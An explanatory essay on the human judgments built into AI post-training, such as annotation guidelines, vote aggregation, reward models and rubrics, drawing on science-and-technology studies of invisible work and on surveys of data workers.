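# Making the Human Judgments in AI Training Visible and Auditable

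## Which human judgments go into training an AI system?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a pretrained model received the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush and then continued with scraps of web pages about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

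Post-training then turns such a model into an assistant, and much of this work depends on people. They write sample questions and good answers, compare the model's answers, list what an answer should contain, and try to provoke bad answers. Attaching a human judgment like these to a piece of data is called annotation, and the people who do it are annotators. Some of the judgments concern facts, but many concern values, such as how blunt an answer may be or when caution should outweigh usefulness. These judgments affect how the finished model behaves, but it contains no list of them. Scholars of science and technology use the term "invisible work" for work that a result needs but that accounts of the result leave out.

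The best-known method for using such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An invented example shows how it works.

### One question about a painkiller

Suppose a user says they have a terrible toothache and asks how much paracetamol they can safely take today. The developer wants later versions of the model to handle questions like this well.

People choose which prompts go into the training set. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took most of the prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from customers who were trying out earlier versions, and annotators wrote others. This choice matters because the prompts determine which subjects the training covers. If the set has many coding questions and few medical ones, how the model responds to a person in pain depends on what carries over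 from its training on other subjects.

Human judgments also go into the annotation guidelines, the written instructions that tell annotators how to judge. When an outside company supplies the annotators, the buyer and supplier agree on the text, and Lambert describes the results as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The guidelines in the painkiller case might contain the line "prefer the more helpful answer unless it could cause harm". This line puts avoiding harm ahead of helpfulness, but guidelines can set a different order. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluations.

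The model then produces two answers. Answer 1 gives only the daily maximum for a healthy adult and the interval between doses. Answer 0 explains that the safe amount depends on the person's health and other medicines, gives no figure, and refers the user to a pharmacist. We assume every statement in both is true.

An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference, usually on a scale that runs from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. Some scales have a midpoint for ties. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale with no tie, but Lambert points out that the developers still reduced the ratings to a binary signal for training. A slight preference for answer 1 would therefore produce the same training signal as a judgment that answer 0 was useless. The two answers, together with a record of which one was judged better, are called a preference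 pair.

Suppose the developer asks five annotators, and three choose answer 1 while two choose answer 0. Such splits are common. The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for so complex a task. Somebody therefore has to choose an aggregation rule, which determines how the five votes are combined. Majority rule records answer 1 and drops the two dissenting votes. The developer could instead record that 60% of the annotators chose answer 1.

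Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right rule for handling disagreement among annotators depends on their role. If they stand in for the designers or report on a plain matter of fact, the developer can treat disagreement as noise, and a yes-or-no result is usually enough. If they serve as evidence of what a community thinks, their disagreement is part of the finding, and reporting only the winning answer misrepresents it.

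### From votes to a trained model

The developer uses many thousands of such comparisons to train a reward model. This is a second model, usually adapted from the language model itself, that takes a question and an answer and returns one number. A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, links the numbers to the votes. In the form that Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out, it reads:

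P(answer 1 beats answer 0) = σ(r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of answers 1 and 0, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 depends only on its score minus answer 0's score. Equal scores give 0.5. If answer 1 scores 2.4 and answer 0 scores 1.4, the difference is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the probability is about 1/1.37, or 0.73, so the reward model predicts that about 73 in 100 annotators would choose answer 1. Scores of 9 and 8 would give the same prediction, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

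Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so the aggregation rule affects how far apart the scores end up. If the developer trains on all five votes, the best fit for this pair taken alone is a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4. If the developer keeps only the majority's verdict, training widens the difference as far as the rest of the data and the training settings allow.

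In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage and no human labels. So three people's preference for giving the figure, pooled with thousands of other choices, can affect replies about sleeping pills or cough syrup that no annotator read. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, use the same human choices but skip the reward model and train on the preference pairs directly.

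### Rubrics, model graders, written principles and red-teaming

Comparing answers is now only one of the ways human judgment enters training. Another is the rubric, a list of criteria, often with points, that a person or program uses to score an answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses about the simplest version, in which a language model marks each criterion pass or fail and the reward is the fraction passed. A rubric for the painkiller question might have four criteria: the answer states the correct maximum, gets to the point at once, mentions other medicines, and refers the user to a pharmacist. Answer 1 passes the first two and answer 0 the last two, so they tie at 0.5. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the more general form, a weighted sum. If the correct maximum has three times the weight of each other criterion, answer 1 wins by four points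 to two.

A model grader is a model that applies a rubric or a set of principles in place of a human annotator. Much of its appeal is its low cost. In one experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), grading for 50 training steps cost roughly $12, with a pool of 402 prompts that had an average of about seven expert-curated criteria each. Models can also draft the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to derive 7 to 20 items per prompt from reference answers in medicine and science, and to label each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

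Written principles, such as a constitution or a model specification, state how a developer wants its model to behave. They cover every subject, while a rubric may cover a single question. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model compares answers using such principles, and Buyl and colleagues cite the company's explanation that each comparison is based on only one of them. A principle that favours care for the user's health would still leave the grader to decide whether care means giving the figure or the referral.

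Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults. A red-teamer might pose as a nurse, or disguise the painkiller question in a dozen ways, to see whether the model ever recommends a dangerous dose. The red-teamer decides which disguises are worth trying and what counts as a failure, and the developer may then use the failures to train the model.

By 2026, models have taken over much of the comparing and marking. Lambert recalls that people were once the only source of good answers and reliable comparisons, and says that, aside from preference data, human data is now needed mainly for writing prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) focuses on datasets in which AI labels outnumber human ones because they are cheap, and on the bias that arises when the two sources prefer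 different answers.

The human work in AI training has become more specialised, and there is little sign of it declining. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. One of those platforms, Mercor, plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, which 凤凰网 carried in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), explains that a computer can test whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work in their field looks like.

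### Facts, values and who decides

InstructGPT's annotators ranked each answer and filled in a form about it. On the form, they marked yes or no for whether the answer contained invented content (hallucination), whether it expressed a moral judgment, and whether it gave harmful advice.

The item on harmful advice is hard to answer for the painkiller case. Toxicologists can establish what dose of paracetamol damages the liver and whether the figure in answer 1 is correct. Most people who ask have a toothache and want a number, but a few have liver disease and should take less, and occasionally someone who asks may be thinking of an overdose. Even if the figure is correct, whether giving it alone is harmful advice depends on how much inconvenience to the many is worth accepting to protect the few, which toxicology can't settle. Two toxicologists who agree on every number could therefore tick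 different boxes, and a reader of the form could not tell whether they disagreed about the toxicology or about the acceptable risk. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier used a broader question, whether an output was potentially harmful, and dropped it because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

Annotation questions also differ in whose view they collect, as Coyne points out. "Would most people find this answer reckless?" is a question about values, but it has a factual answer that a survey could find. Annotators asked "Is this answer reckless?" give their own view, and those asked "Does it fit company policy?" apply the developer's. If the guidelines don't specify which question to answer, one label will mix all three kinds of answer.

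It also helps to distinguish the people who set the standard from those who apply it and those who combine the results. Whoever wrote "unless it could cause harm" set a standard. The five annotators applied it, as a model grader also can. An engineer combined the results by choosing majority rule; in a rubric, the weights determine how results are combined. All of these people have discretion, the room that a rule leaves to the person or model applying it, although the engineer's choices are easy to mistake for routine record-keeping. For example, developers sometimes test annotators against the developers' own answers and drop those who diverge too often. If one of the three who favoured answer 1 fails that test, the vote becomes a two-two tie. Anyone who objects to how the trained model talks about painkillers would need to know which of these people made the judgment they disagree with.

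### What the final label leaves out

The training file usually doesn't record why an annotator preferred an answer. At its simplest, it contains the question, the two answers and a mark beside one of them. Buyl and colleagues observe that a bare choice fails to capture the annotator's reasons, hides how the annotator balanced conflicting principles, and gives little guidance on how to judge a different wording. For example, one of the two people who preferred answer 0 believes that a chatbot should never state a dose, while the other would have welcomed the dose if it had come with a warning about liver disease. Their labels are identical, but they would disagree about a third answer that gives both the dose and the warning. The reward model will still score that answer, even though nothing in the file could be used to predict the disagreement.

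If the developer published the file, the judgment would become visible, because an outsider could see that somebody preferred answer 1. It would be auditable only if records also let an outsider reconstruct who decided what, under which instruction, and challenge the decision. For the painkiller pair, that would require at least the version of the guidelines in force at the time, the five separate votes, some indication of what the annotators knew about medicine, the aggregation rule, and a person obliged to answer objections. The annotators' names seem unnecessary, since a code for each would probably do.

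Written principles can be visible in the same limited way. OpenAI's published Model Spec details what the company wants its models to do, but Lambert notes that outsiders do not know exactly how it translates into data collection. Reward models were even more obscure when Lambert, Gilbert and Zick wrote *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), which reports finding very few accounts of how developers trained and evaluated them. Judges also have a great deal of discretion, but Buyl and colleagues stress that legal precedent builds up case by case, with time for review and correction, whereas a choice made in training can repeat across millions of conversations with no built-in review.

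Interviewing the annotators would recover only part of what the file omits. The Verge's feature follows a woman it calls Katya, who joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria through Mercor. Managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training or for what purpose. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes annotators in Kenya who worked on projects with code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst" and did not know what their labels were for. An annotator in that position could still explain why answer 1 seemed better, but only the developer or its supplier could say which model the choice was used to train and whether it was kept after the votes were counted.

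## What makes work invisible, and what happens when it is made visible?

The annotators in Kenya did not know what their labels were for. The client behind "Pillbox Bratwurst" did, but may never have seen the annotators at work. Star and Strauss (1999) argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and these indicators change with the setting. The article belongs to science and technology studies (STS), which examines how scientific and technical work gets done and whose interests shape it.

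For the painkiller question, an engineer's indicator is the mark beside answer 1, while a manager at the company that supplies the annotators may look at how many minutes the comparison took. Neither indicator would show that an annotator had hesitated over liver disease.

### How work drops out of sight

*A Web on the Wind* (Nardi, 1998), an introduction to a collection of studies on invisible work, summarises three of the ways Star and Strauss say work becomes invisible. One is that people treat the worker as a "non-person". A domestic worker may spend all day in front of a family that notices only the clean house. Some AI companies go further and present the worker as a machine. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) describes workers in Madagascar who watched camera feeds day and night and reported anything unusual, while the customer believed that the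 cameras themselves were intelligent.

Work can also go unnoticed even when people can see the worker. Everyone on a hospital ward can see the nurses, but few people would list calming a frightened patient among the day's treatments. Similarly, colleagues can see the engineer who chose majority rule for the painkiller votes without noticing that the choice was a judgment.

In the remaining form, people and their work disappear into numbers. Nardi's example of the harm this can do comes from Michael Muller's study of telephone operators at US West, a large American phone company. Phone companies often regarded the job as routine and scripted it second by second. Muller found that operators worked out what callers with muddled requests needed. The designers of a partly automated directory service had planned for a standard call and missed how much calls varied, and their design was poor. Muller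 and colleagues then redesigned the service with a method that draws on workers' knowledge of the job. Customers and operators accepted the new version more readily, and inquiries took less time.

Annotators have their own version of the standard call, the "average estimated time" for a task. Recent evidence on it comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by AWU-CWA (a union of workers at Google's parent company) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. "Data workers" includes content moderators and some writers as well as annotators. The groups recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer, and the percentages are a poor guide to the whole workforce. The survey is more useful for showing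 which practices exist and how they affect a judgment.

Of the respondents, 69% had to meet estimated times, and more than half of those said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, when the video could last three hours. Any extra minutes were unpaid. The label doesn't show whether the worker watched the whole video or skipped through it.

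Strauss and others use the term "articulation work" for the effort that gets a job back on track when something unexpected happens. Formal job descriptions usually omit it, since nobody can list the surprises in advance. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects for the contractor Accenture, described work of this kind to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. After AI tools arrived, clients complained about errors and wanted proof that the tool had introduced them. Kirk said that answering these complaints seemed to take the writers a quarter of their day. They searched old versions of the text for the source of each error, and then had to fix the error whether or not the tool had introduced it.

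For an annotator, articulation work includes deciding how the guidelines apply to an answer their author didn't anticipate, and skipping or escalating a task that can't be finished in the time allowed. More than 60% of respondents in the survey said they skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the estimated times were too short. Skipping tasks affects the data as well as the worker. If annotators skip long medical answers, the finished dataset will contain fewer of them, and unless the supplier logs the skips, the developer may assume there were few medical questions to begin with.

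### Why people notice infrastructure when it breaks

Annotation also disappears because other people build on it. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) studied software meant to link about 1,400 biologists, in some 120 laboratories, who worked on a tiny worm. Over three years they interviewed and observed more than 100 of these biologists. Most said they liked the system, but it failed to become infrastructure because most had not signed on, and many turned to the early web instead.

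Star and Ruhleder concluded that it makes more sense to ask when something is infrastructure than what infrastructure is. A cook relies on water pipes without thinking about them, while a plumber's job is to work on them. Star and Ruhleder list eight properties of infrastructure. It sits inside other structures, supports tasks without being reassembled each time, and reaches beyond a single event or place. Newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join a group. It both shapes and reflects a community's habits, and it follows standards that let it connect to other tools. It inherits the limits of earlier systems, as when optical fibres run along old railway lines. Finally, it becomes visible when it breaks.

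A file of preference pairs fits this description well. The engineer who loads it into a training run takes it for granted, as a cook does the water supply, while the annotators struggle all day with the guidelines behind it. The file also inherits limits. For example, Anthropic's developers reduced their eight-point ratings to a binary signal.

The idea that breakdown reveals infrastructure is less helpful for value judgments. A washed-out bridge is a failure for everyone who wants to cross. But if annotators' choices have taught a chatbot never to state a dose of paracetamol, nothing crashes. The person with toothache sees a failure, while the developer may see only a polite and cautious answer. Star and Ruhleder make a related point about the internet, which does not work for a blind person without a Braille terminal, however well it works for others. A developer that waits for something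 to break will therefore mainly find the judgments that cause trouble for people it hears from.

In an alternative approach called infrastructural inversion, STS researchers deliberately make background arrangements their main subject. *What a Difference a Name Makes*, a chapter of Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), gives one reason to do this. The public can argue about a nuclear bomb more easily than about how insurers code their data, even though the codes affect markets and determine which groups appear in the records.

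*Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) applies this method to technology companies. It describes Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software firm. Francine and some coworkers learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families, and she and a colleague drafted a letter objecting to helping that client. A senior executive's reply amounted to "do your job", and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client instead. Nobody using the software could tell that employees had objected. Wong concentrates on engineers, designers and managers and mostly leaves out outsourced data work, but the case is relevant to annotation because the people who write the guidelines are often employees like Francine, and a study that interviewed only annotators would miss a dispute like this.

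### How nurses put their work on record

An official list of tasks is an obvious remedy for invisible work, and people write such lists for a purpose. *Making work visible* (Suchman, 2016, a reprint of a 1995 article) treats any representation of work as an interpretation made by people in a particular position, which serves particular interests. The Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) is a revealing case because nursing researchers created it themselves to win recognition for nurses.

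Nurses had reason to want their work made visible. Bowker, Star and Spasser's *Classifying Nursing Work* quotes a 1990 textbook on how some hospitals handled nurses' notes. After a patient went home, staff removed the notes from the file, stored them somewhere less accessible, and destroyed them once the legal time limit had passed. Accountants frequently included the cost of nursing in the price of the room. "I am not a bed!" one nurse objected. Nurses had also contributed to the gap in the record. Many felt that writing took time from patients, and few wrote care plans, even though hospital accreditation required them.

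A team in Iowa drafted a list of what nurses do, which a network of nurses then tested and revised through surveys, focus groups and regional meetings. The original system had 336 interventions, grouped into six domains and 26 classes, each with a label, a definition, a set of activities and background reading. Some interventions are technical, such as giving pain relief into the space around the spinal cord. Others are hard to assign to a particular moment in a shift. The entry for humour lists fifteen activities, including finding out what kind of joke the patient appreciates and encouraging silliness.

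The team wanted comparability, visibility and control, and found that more of one often meant less of another. Comparability requires a term to mean the same thing in every hospital. Yet tests suggested that a specialty would routinely use only 20% to 80% of the terms, and a hospital for the elderly has no use for "Newborn Care". The team decided that hospitals had to adopt all the labels and definitions but could modestly change the activities listed under them. Two hospitals could then both record "humour" for things that had little in common. The label "harmful" poses the same problem when two annotation teams apply it under different guidelines.

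The team chose to leave some work invisible for strategic reasons. The first two editions left out administrative care because the team thought it more urgent to establish nursing as a hands-on clinical discipline. The first edition also omitted leech therapy. There was enough research to support including it, but the team feared that critics would seize on its medieval associations. By the second edition, the team felt that its credentials were secure and included leech therapy.

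Control here means the nurse's own discretion. A very detailed list would let a hospital split an intervention into parts and give the easy ones to lower-paid staff. The Iowa team therefore named the interventions but defined the activities loosely, which Bowker and colleagues call "a judicious level of ambiguity". Some of the hospitals testing the system instead hoped that software could produce a single, fixed set of activities for each diagnosis.

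### The work that is missing twice

When a list is presented as complete, the work it omits becomes harder to notice. Before NIC, an administrator who found no record of a nurse's morning had reason to doubt that the records were complete. NIC was designed to make nursing visible, but its early editions had no entry for a head nurse's work arranging cover for absent colleagues. An administrator who relied on the catalogue could more easily conclude that nothing worth recording had happened that morning. Bowker and Star describe such work as doubly invisible.

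The omission is also hard to prove. Bowker and colleagues point out that showing a classification has overlooked something takes records, and the records contain what the classification already has a category for. The form InstructGPT's annotators filled in has this weakness. Suppose an annotator disliked an answer because it talked down to the user. If the form has no box for condescension, an analyst who later counts the ticked boxes will find no complaints about it and may report that annotators didn't mind.

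Recording work also lets managers count it. Ina Wagner studied computerised care plans in French and Austrian hospitals, where nurses stood to gain recognition but risked having to fit their practice to employers' "billable categories". Nurses using a system that assigned a length of time to each care activity learned to assess patients' needs in terms of working time. A cost-cutting administrator might use NIC to reassign nurses' tasks, though this danger was still a forecast when Bowker and Star wrote. Joanne McCloskey, one of NIC's two main architects, accepted that risk because she thought it better for nurses to face such questions openly. Bowker and colleagues judged the downsides of visibility to be "as yet uncertain", which seems fair given that their strongest evidence of harm came from other systems.

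Annotators are already measured a great deal, and many can't tell what is being measured. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked workers whether employers had clearly stated the metrics they must meet to stay in good standing. Only 14% said the metrics were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One worker had no idea what the metrics were used for and could not get a straight answer. Another said that reviewers rejected work without explanation, which left no way to improve. These workers can't see the standard they are held to, even though the supplier can see their speed and scores.

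Suchman's point applies to both sides of this dispute. A supplier's dashboard shows annotation as speed and accuracy because the supplier sells those things to clients. The invitation to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* stated that the results would inform public policy and support organisations building worker power. Unsurprisingly, the survey has much more on pay and suspensions than on what annotators chose and why. The bias doesn't make the testimony false, but someone investigating how a model came to withhold doses would need a different kind of evidence.

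### Annotators seldom write the list

The comparison with nursing fails on who writes the categories, because nurses could propose categories for NIC. One researcher whose intervention the Iowa team had rejected for lack of evidence planned to publish a paper on it and apply again. Some nurses still criticised NIC. William Cody, writing to the team in a nursing journal, objected that it adopted the language of a single school of thought. At one of four test sites, practising nurses said that learning NIC and the new computer system was like having to speak the language of a different foreign country every day, and that they had gone from experts to novices.

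Annotators typically work with categories set by people above them. A fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often seemed thrown together, with three or four revisions in quick succession. A worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers to be rated. A business expert who used to work on the platform Outlier had a response marked down by someone without that expertise, and said that the projects were subjective, "but they like to say it is objective". Managers often advised workers to raise their average with more good work instead of appealing. The Iowa team had left its categories loose to protect nurses' judgment, whereas annotators work with loose categories they did not choose, and a reviewer can still mark them wrong.

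Their position also makes it harder for workers to organise a list of their own. Survey respondents named 28 companies as employers, and the median worker had been in the job for a year. On some Google projects, the contractor GlobalLogic employs part of the workforce directly and the rest through at least seven staffing firms. Confidentiality agreements prevent workers from describing their tasks even on a résumé. An outsider trying to find out who wrote one line of the guidelines might have to ask three companies, and the person who applied that line may have left the job.

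Some workers have tried to describe the job in their own terms. Tech Policy Press discusses the Data Workers' Inquiry, which revives a method Karl Marx used in 1880, when he wrote 100 questions for workers about the details of their jobs. This method lets workers write their own accounts again, but it cannot give them access to records they never held, such as the aggregation rule.

Many highly paid experts write the criteria themselves, as the Iowa nurses did, but for a different purpose. The Iowa team worried that a detailed list would let hospitals move tasks to cheaper staff. When a lawyer writes a rubric for contract review, the client wants a model to be able to do the review, so moving the work away from lawyers is part of the plan. PYMNTS reported pay of $400 an hour for lawyers, but many lower-paid workers also see their jobs this way. In the 2025 survey, where median pay was $15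 an hour, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% their own.

Hiring experts doesn't ensure that expertise informs the label either. One worker with a PhD said that a company had recruited specialists in areas of biology and then, with one exception, gave them the same tasks as everyone else. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage the people rating its Gemini model's answers to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Under the newer policy, someone who had checked the tone of the painkiller answer but not the dose could give it a good rating.

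Discretion also has different effects in nursing and annotation. A nurse who decides that a patient needs a joke more than a leaflet helps that patient whether or not anyone records the decision, and the patient can object on the spot. An annotator's judgment affects the model only through the label, and the people it eventually affects are strangers who can't ask about it. The nurses' case for leaving some discretion unrecorded is therefore weaker for annotation, although annotators may need more protection from their employers.

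### Seeing the worker and seeing the judgment

Campaigns for data workers and proposals for auditing AI both aim for visibility, but not necessarily of the same thing. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management research, sorts the cases in Star and Strauss by whether the worker, the product of the work, or both are hidden. For annotation, the useful distinction is between the worker and the judgment.

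*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* identifies Kirn Gill II by his full name and photograph, but does not show the individual judgments he makes. Gill works on Google search for the contractor Telus. He explains that he compares the results of two versions of the search algorithm, ranking them by how well they meet the user's needs and by page quality. The paper includes what he earns and what he thinks of his employer, but not how he ranked any particular page or which instruction he followed when a popular page was also misleading.

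A developer could do the reverse with the painkiller question by publishing the votes and the guidelines without naming the people who voted. Outsiders could then dispute the preference for answer 1 without knowing anything about those people, who might still be earning too little to live on. Williams and Miceli insist that visibility "is certainly not enough" and call for fair pay, enforceable labour standards and ways for workers to take part in decisions. Meeting these demands is a separate task from publishing the votes and guidelines, and a developer could do either without the other.

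The two aims can also conflict, because a record detailed enough for an auditor to check the work is also detailed enough for an employer to monitor the workers. Suppliers often use automated systems to flag people who miss their metrics. In the survey, 31% of respondents said an employer had suspended them, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. If the supplier counts a vote against the majority as an error, the two annotators who preferred answer 0 would have good reason to guess what the other three will say next time and vote the same way. The three-to-two split would then become a unanimous result, and the file would show agreement produced by the supplier's own monitoring. How often this happens is unclear, but the Iowa researchers knew the general pattern. In 1985, McCloskey and a colleague observed that nurses arrange their care around the forms they have to complete.

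A study of ride-hail drivers, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, suggests why it matters what workers can add to a record. Drivers found the apps' constant monitoring oppressive, but some could "caption" it by setting one metric against another, supplying context or getting other people to bear witness. The study distinguishes being watched from being seen. Annotators told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they struggled with being unable to give detailed feedback on a model's answers. A space for reasons beside each vote would let them caption their work, provided that the people who decide on suspensions could not use those reasons against them.

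Timing data is harder to handle. An auditor has good reason to check whether someone spent five minutes on a three-hour video, but a supplier could use the same figure to push that person to work faster. Publishing the times for a whole batch of tasks, but not for each annotator, would let the auditor find rushed work without giving the supplier a new way to single anyone out.

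## Whose values count when people label data and compare answers?

Before anyone compares the two painkiller answers, the developer has to decide who the annotators will be, what to ask them and how to check their work. Afterwards it has to decide how to combine their votes. Coyne treats these four steps (selection, instruction, validation and aggregation) as the main choices in an annotation project. They can look like quality control, but they also determine whose values reach the model. Three companies made these choices very differently in 2022.

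### The same four choices in three early chatbots

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues checked how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75%. They also wanted people who could recognise offensive speech about many groups. They could not legally hire on demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Of the 19 annotators who later answered a survey, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian, and three-quarters were under 35.

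Anthropic selected people for their writing. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers began with US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers assessed how sophisticated and varied those workers' conversations with the model were. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They may be right, but selecting people this way gives fluent writers more say over what counts as harmful.

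The instructions differed even more. OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed ones and answered questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic largely let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it told them that lying isn't helpful. DeepMind built its chatbot Sparrow around 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked annotators to test one rule at a time. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, explain that the developers drew up the rules from research on harmful language and consulted an in-house legal expert about legal, financial and medical advice. They say Sparrow was right to decline some medical questions because answering would have broken a rule. An annotator applying that standard would presumably mark down the painkiller answer that gives the figure, even if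 they thought the user deserved to know it.

OpenAI's cutoff made agreement with its researchers' own opinions the test of good work. Anthropic did not screen annotators for agreement, and later found that they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. The tasks were different, but many of those annotators might have failed OpenAI's test.

Most InstructGPT comparisons went to just one annotator each to save money, so there were no votes to combine and the data could not show disagreement about them. Anthropic left out comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest available preference, so the model was not trained on the most hesitant judgments. In one Sparrow experiment, two annotators checked each conversation, and the researchers counted a rule as broken if either of them thought so. Unlike majority rule, this let a lone objector decide the result.

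### Categories that come from the client

Developers set the terms in all three projects, and fieldwork at commercial annotation companies found much the same. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks in 2019 at two companies that label images. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The one in Sofia relied on about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East. The researchers also held 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers, some at other companies.

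One project in Sofia involved labelling photographs of people for a facial recognition product. In an email, the client told annotators to draw a box around each face and label the person's sex, age and ethnicity. The permitted ethnicities were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The list had no category for people from the Middle East, so most of the annotators could not have labelled their own faces accurately. Yet the annotator who managed the project found the task easy and said that nobody had asked him a question about it. The company's founder said that when in doubt they would ask the client, whose interpretation was usually "the one that makes sense".

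A project in Buenos Aires gave annotators far more freedom. A prospective client wanted them to count the vehicles entering a petrol station and let them invent the categories. They started with five and added more as they went, debating whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Several worried about not knowing what the client expected. Although the choice of categories was theirs, the quality analyst explained that they tried to guess what the client would value most.

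Miceli and colleagues conclude that research on annotators' personal biases has overlooked the hierarchy in which annotators work. Questions passed from annotator to reviewer, team leader, quality analyst and finally client, and staff at several companies defined quality as doing what the client expects. Over time the client's categories came to seem self-evident. The researchers chose companies with clear hierarchies, partly because decisions would be easier to trace there, so the study is better evidence of how categories are imposed than of how often this happens. Some annotators in Sofia also had limited English and gave simplified answers, which may have made them seem more accepting than they were.

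### How much annotators' backgrounds matter

Studies that show the same material to different people find that it matters who does the labelling, although the pattern is inconsistent. Clients therefore do not fully determine the labels.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of age and ethnic groups, to judge the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Annotators answered 16 questions about issues such as harm, bias and misinformation, and one "yes" counted as a judgment that the conversation was unsafe. The researchers removed 19 annotators for poor work and analysed the other 104. In-house safety experts also labelled every conversation, and the majority of annotators disagreed with them on 34% of the set. The experts were usually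 stricter. In 30% of the conversations, they chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. If the researchers had validated annotators against the experts' labels, they would have marked the majority view wrong wherever the two disagreed.

It is less clear how much of the variation in this dataset comes from demographics. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographic details predicted the dataset's ratings only weakly. They predicted ratings much better in other datasets, including one of toxic comments and one about how doctors communicate with patients.

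For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models' ranking depended on who was rating. PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. The subject of the conversation also affected the ranking, as did individual taste, since random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings.

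The researchers then simulated letting a panel of 100 people choose one model for everyone. In the US sample, an all-White panel seemed to do slightly better than a representative one on average across the whole population, but its choices left non-White people worse off. No model would have satisfied most people. A US participant shown the most popular model beside three others picked at random had only a 45% chance of preferring it.

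More recent work has examined how these differences affect the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person scored five answers on five qualities. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants did. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so the average for women, for example, doesn't reliably predict one woman's rating.

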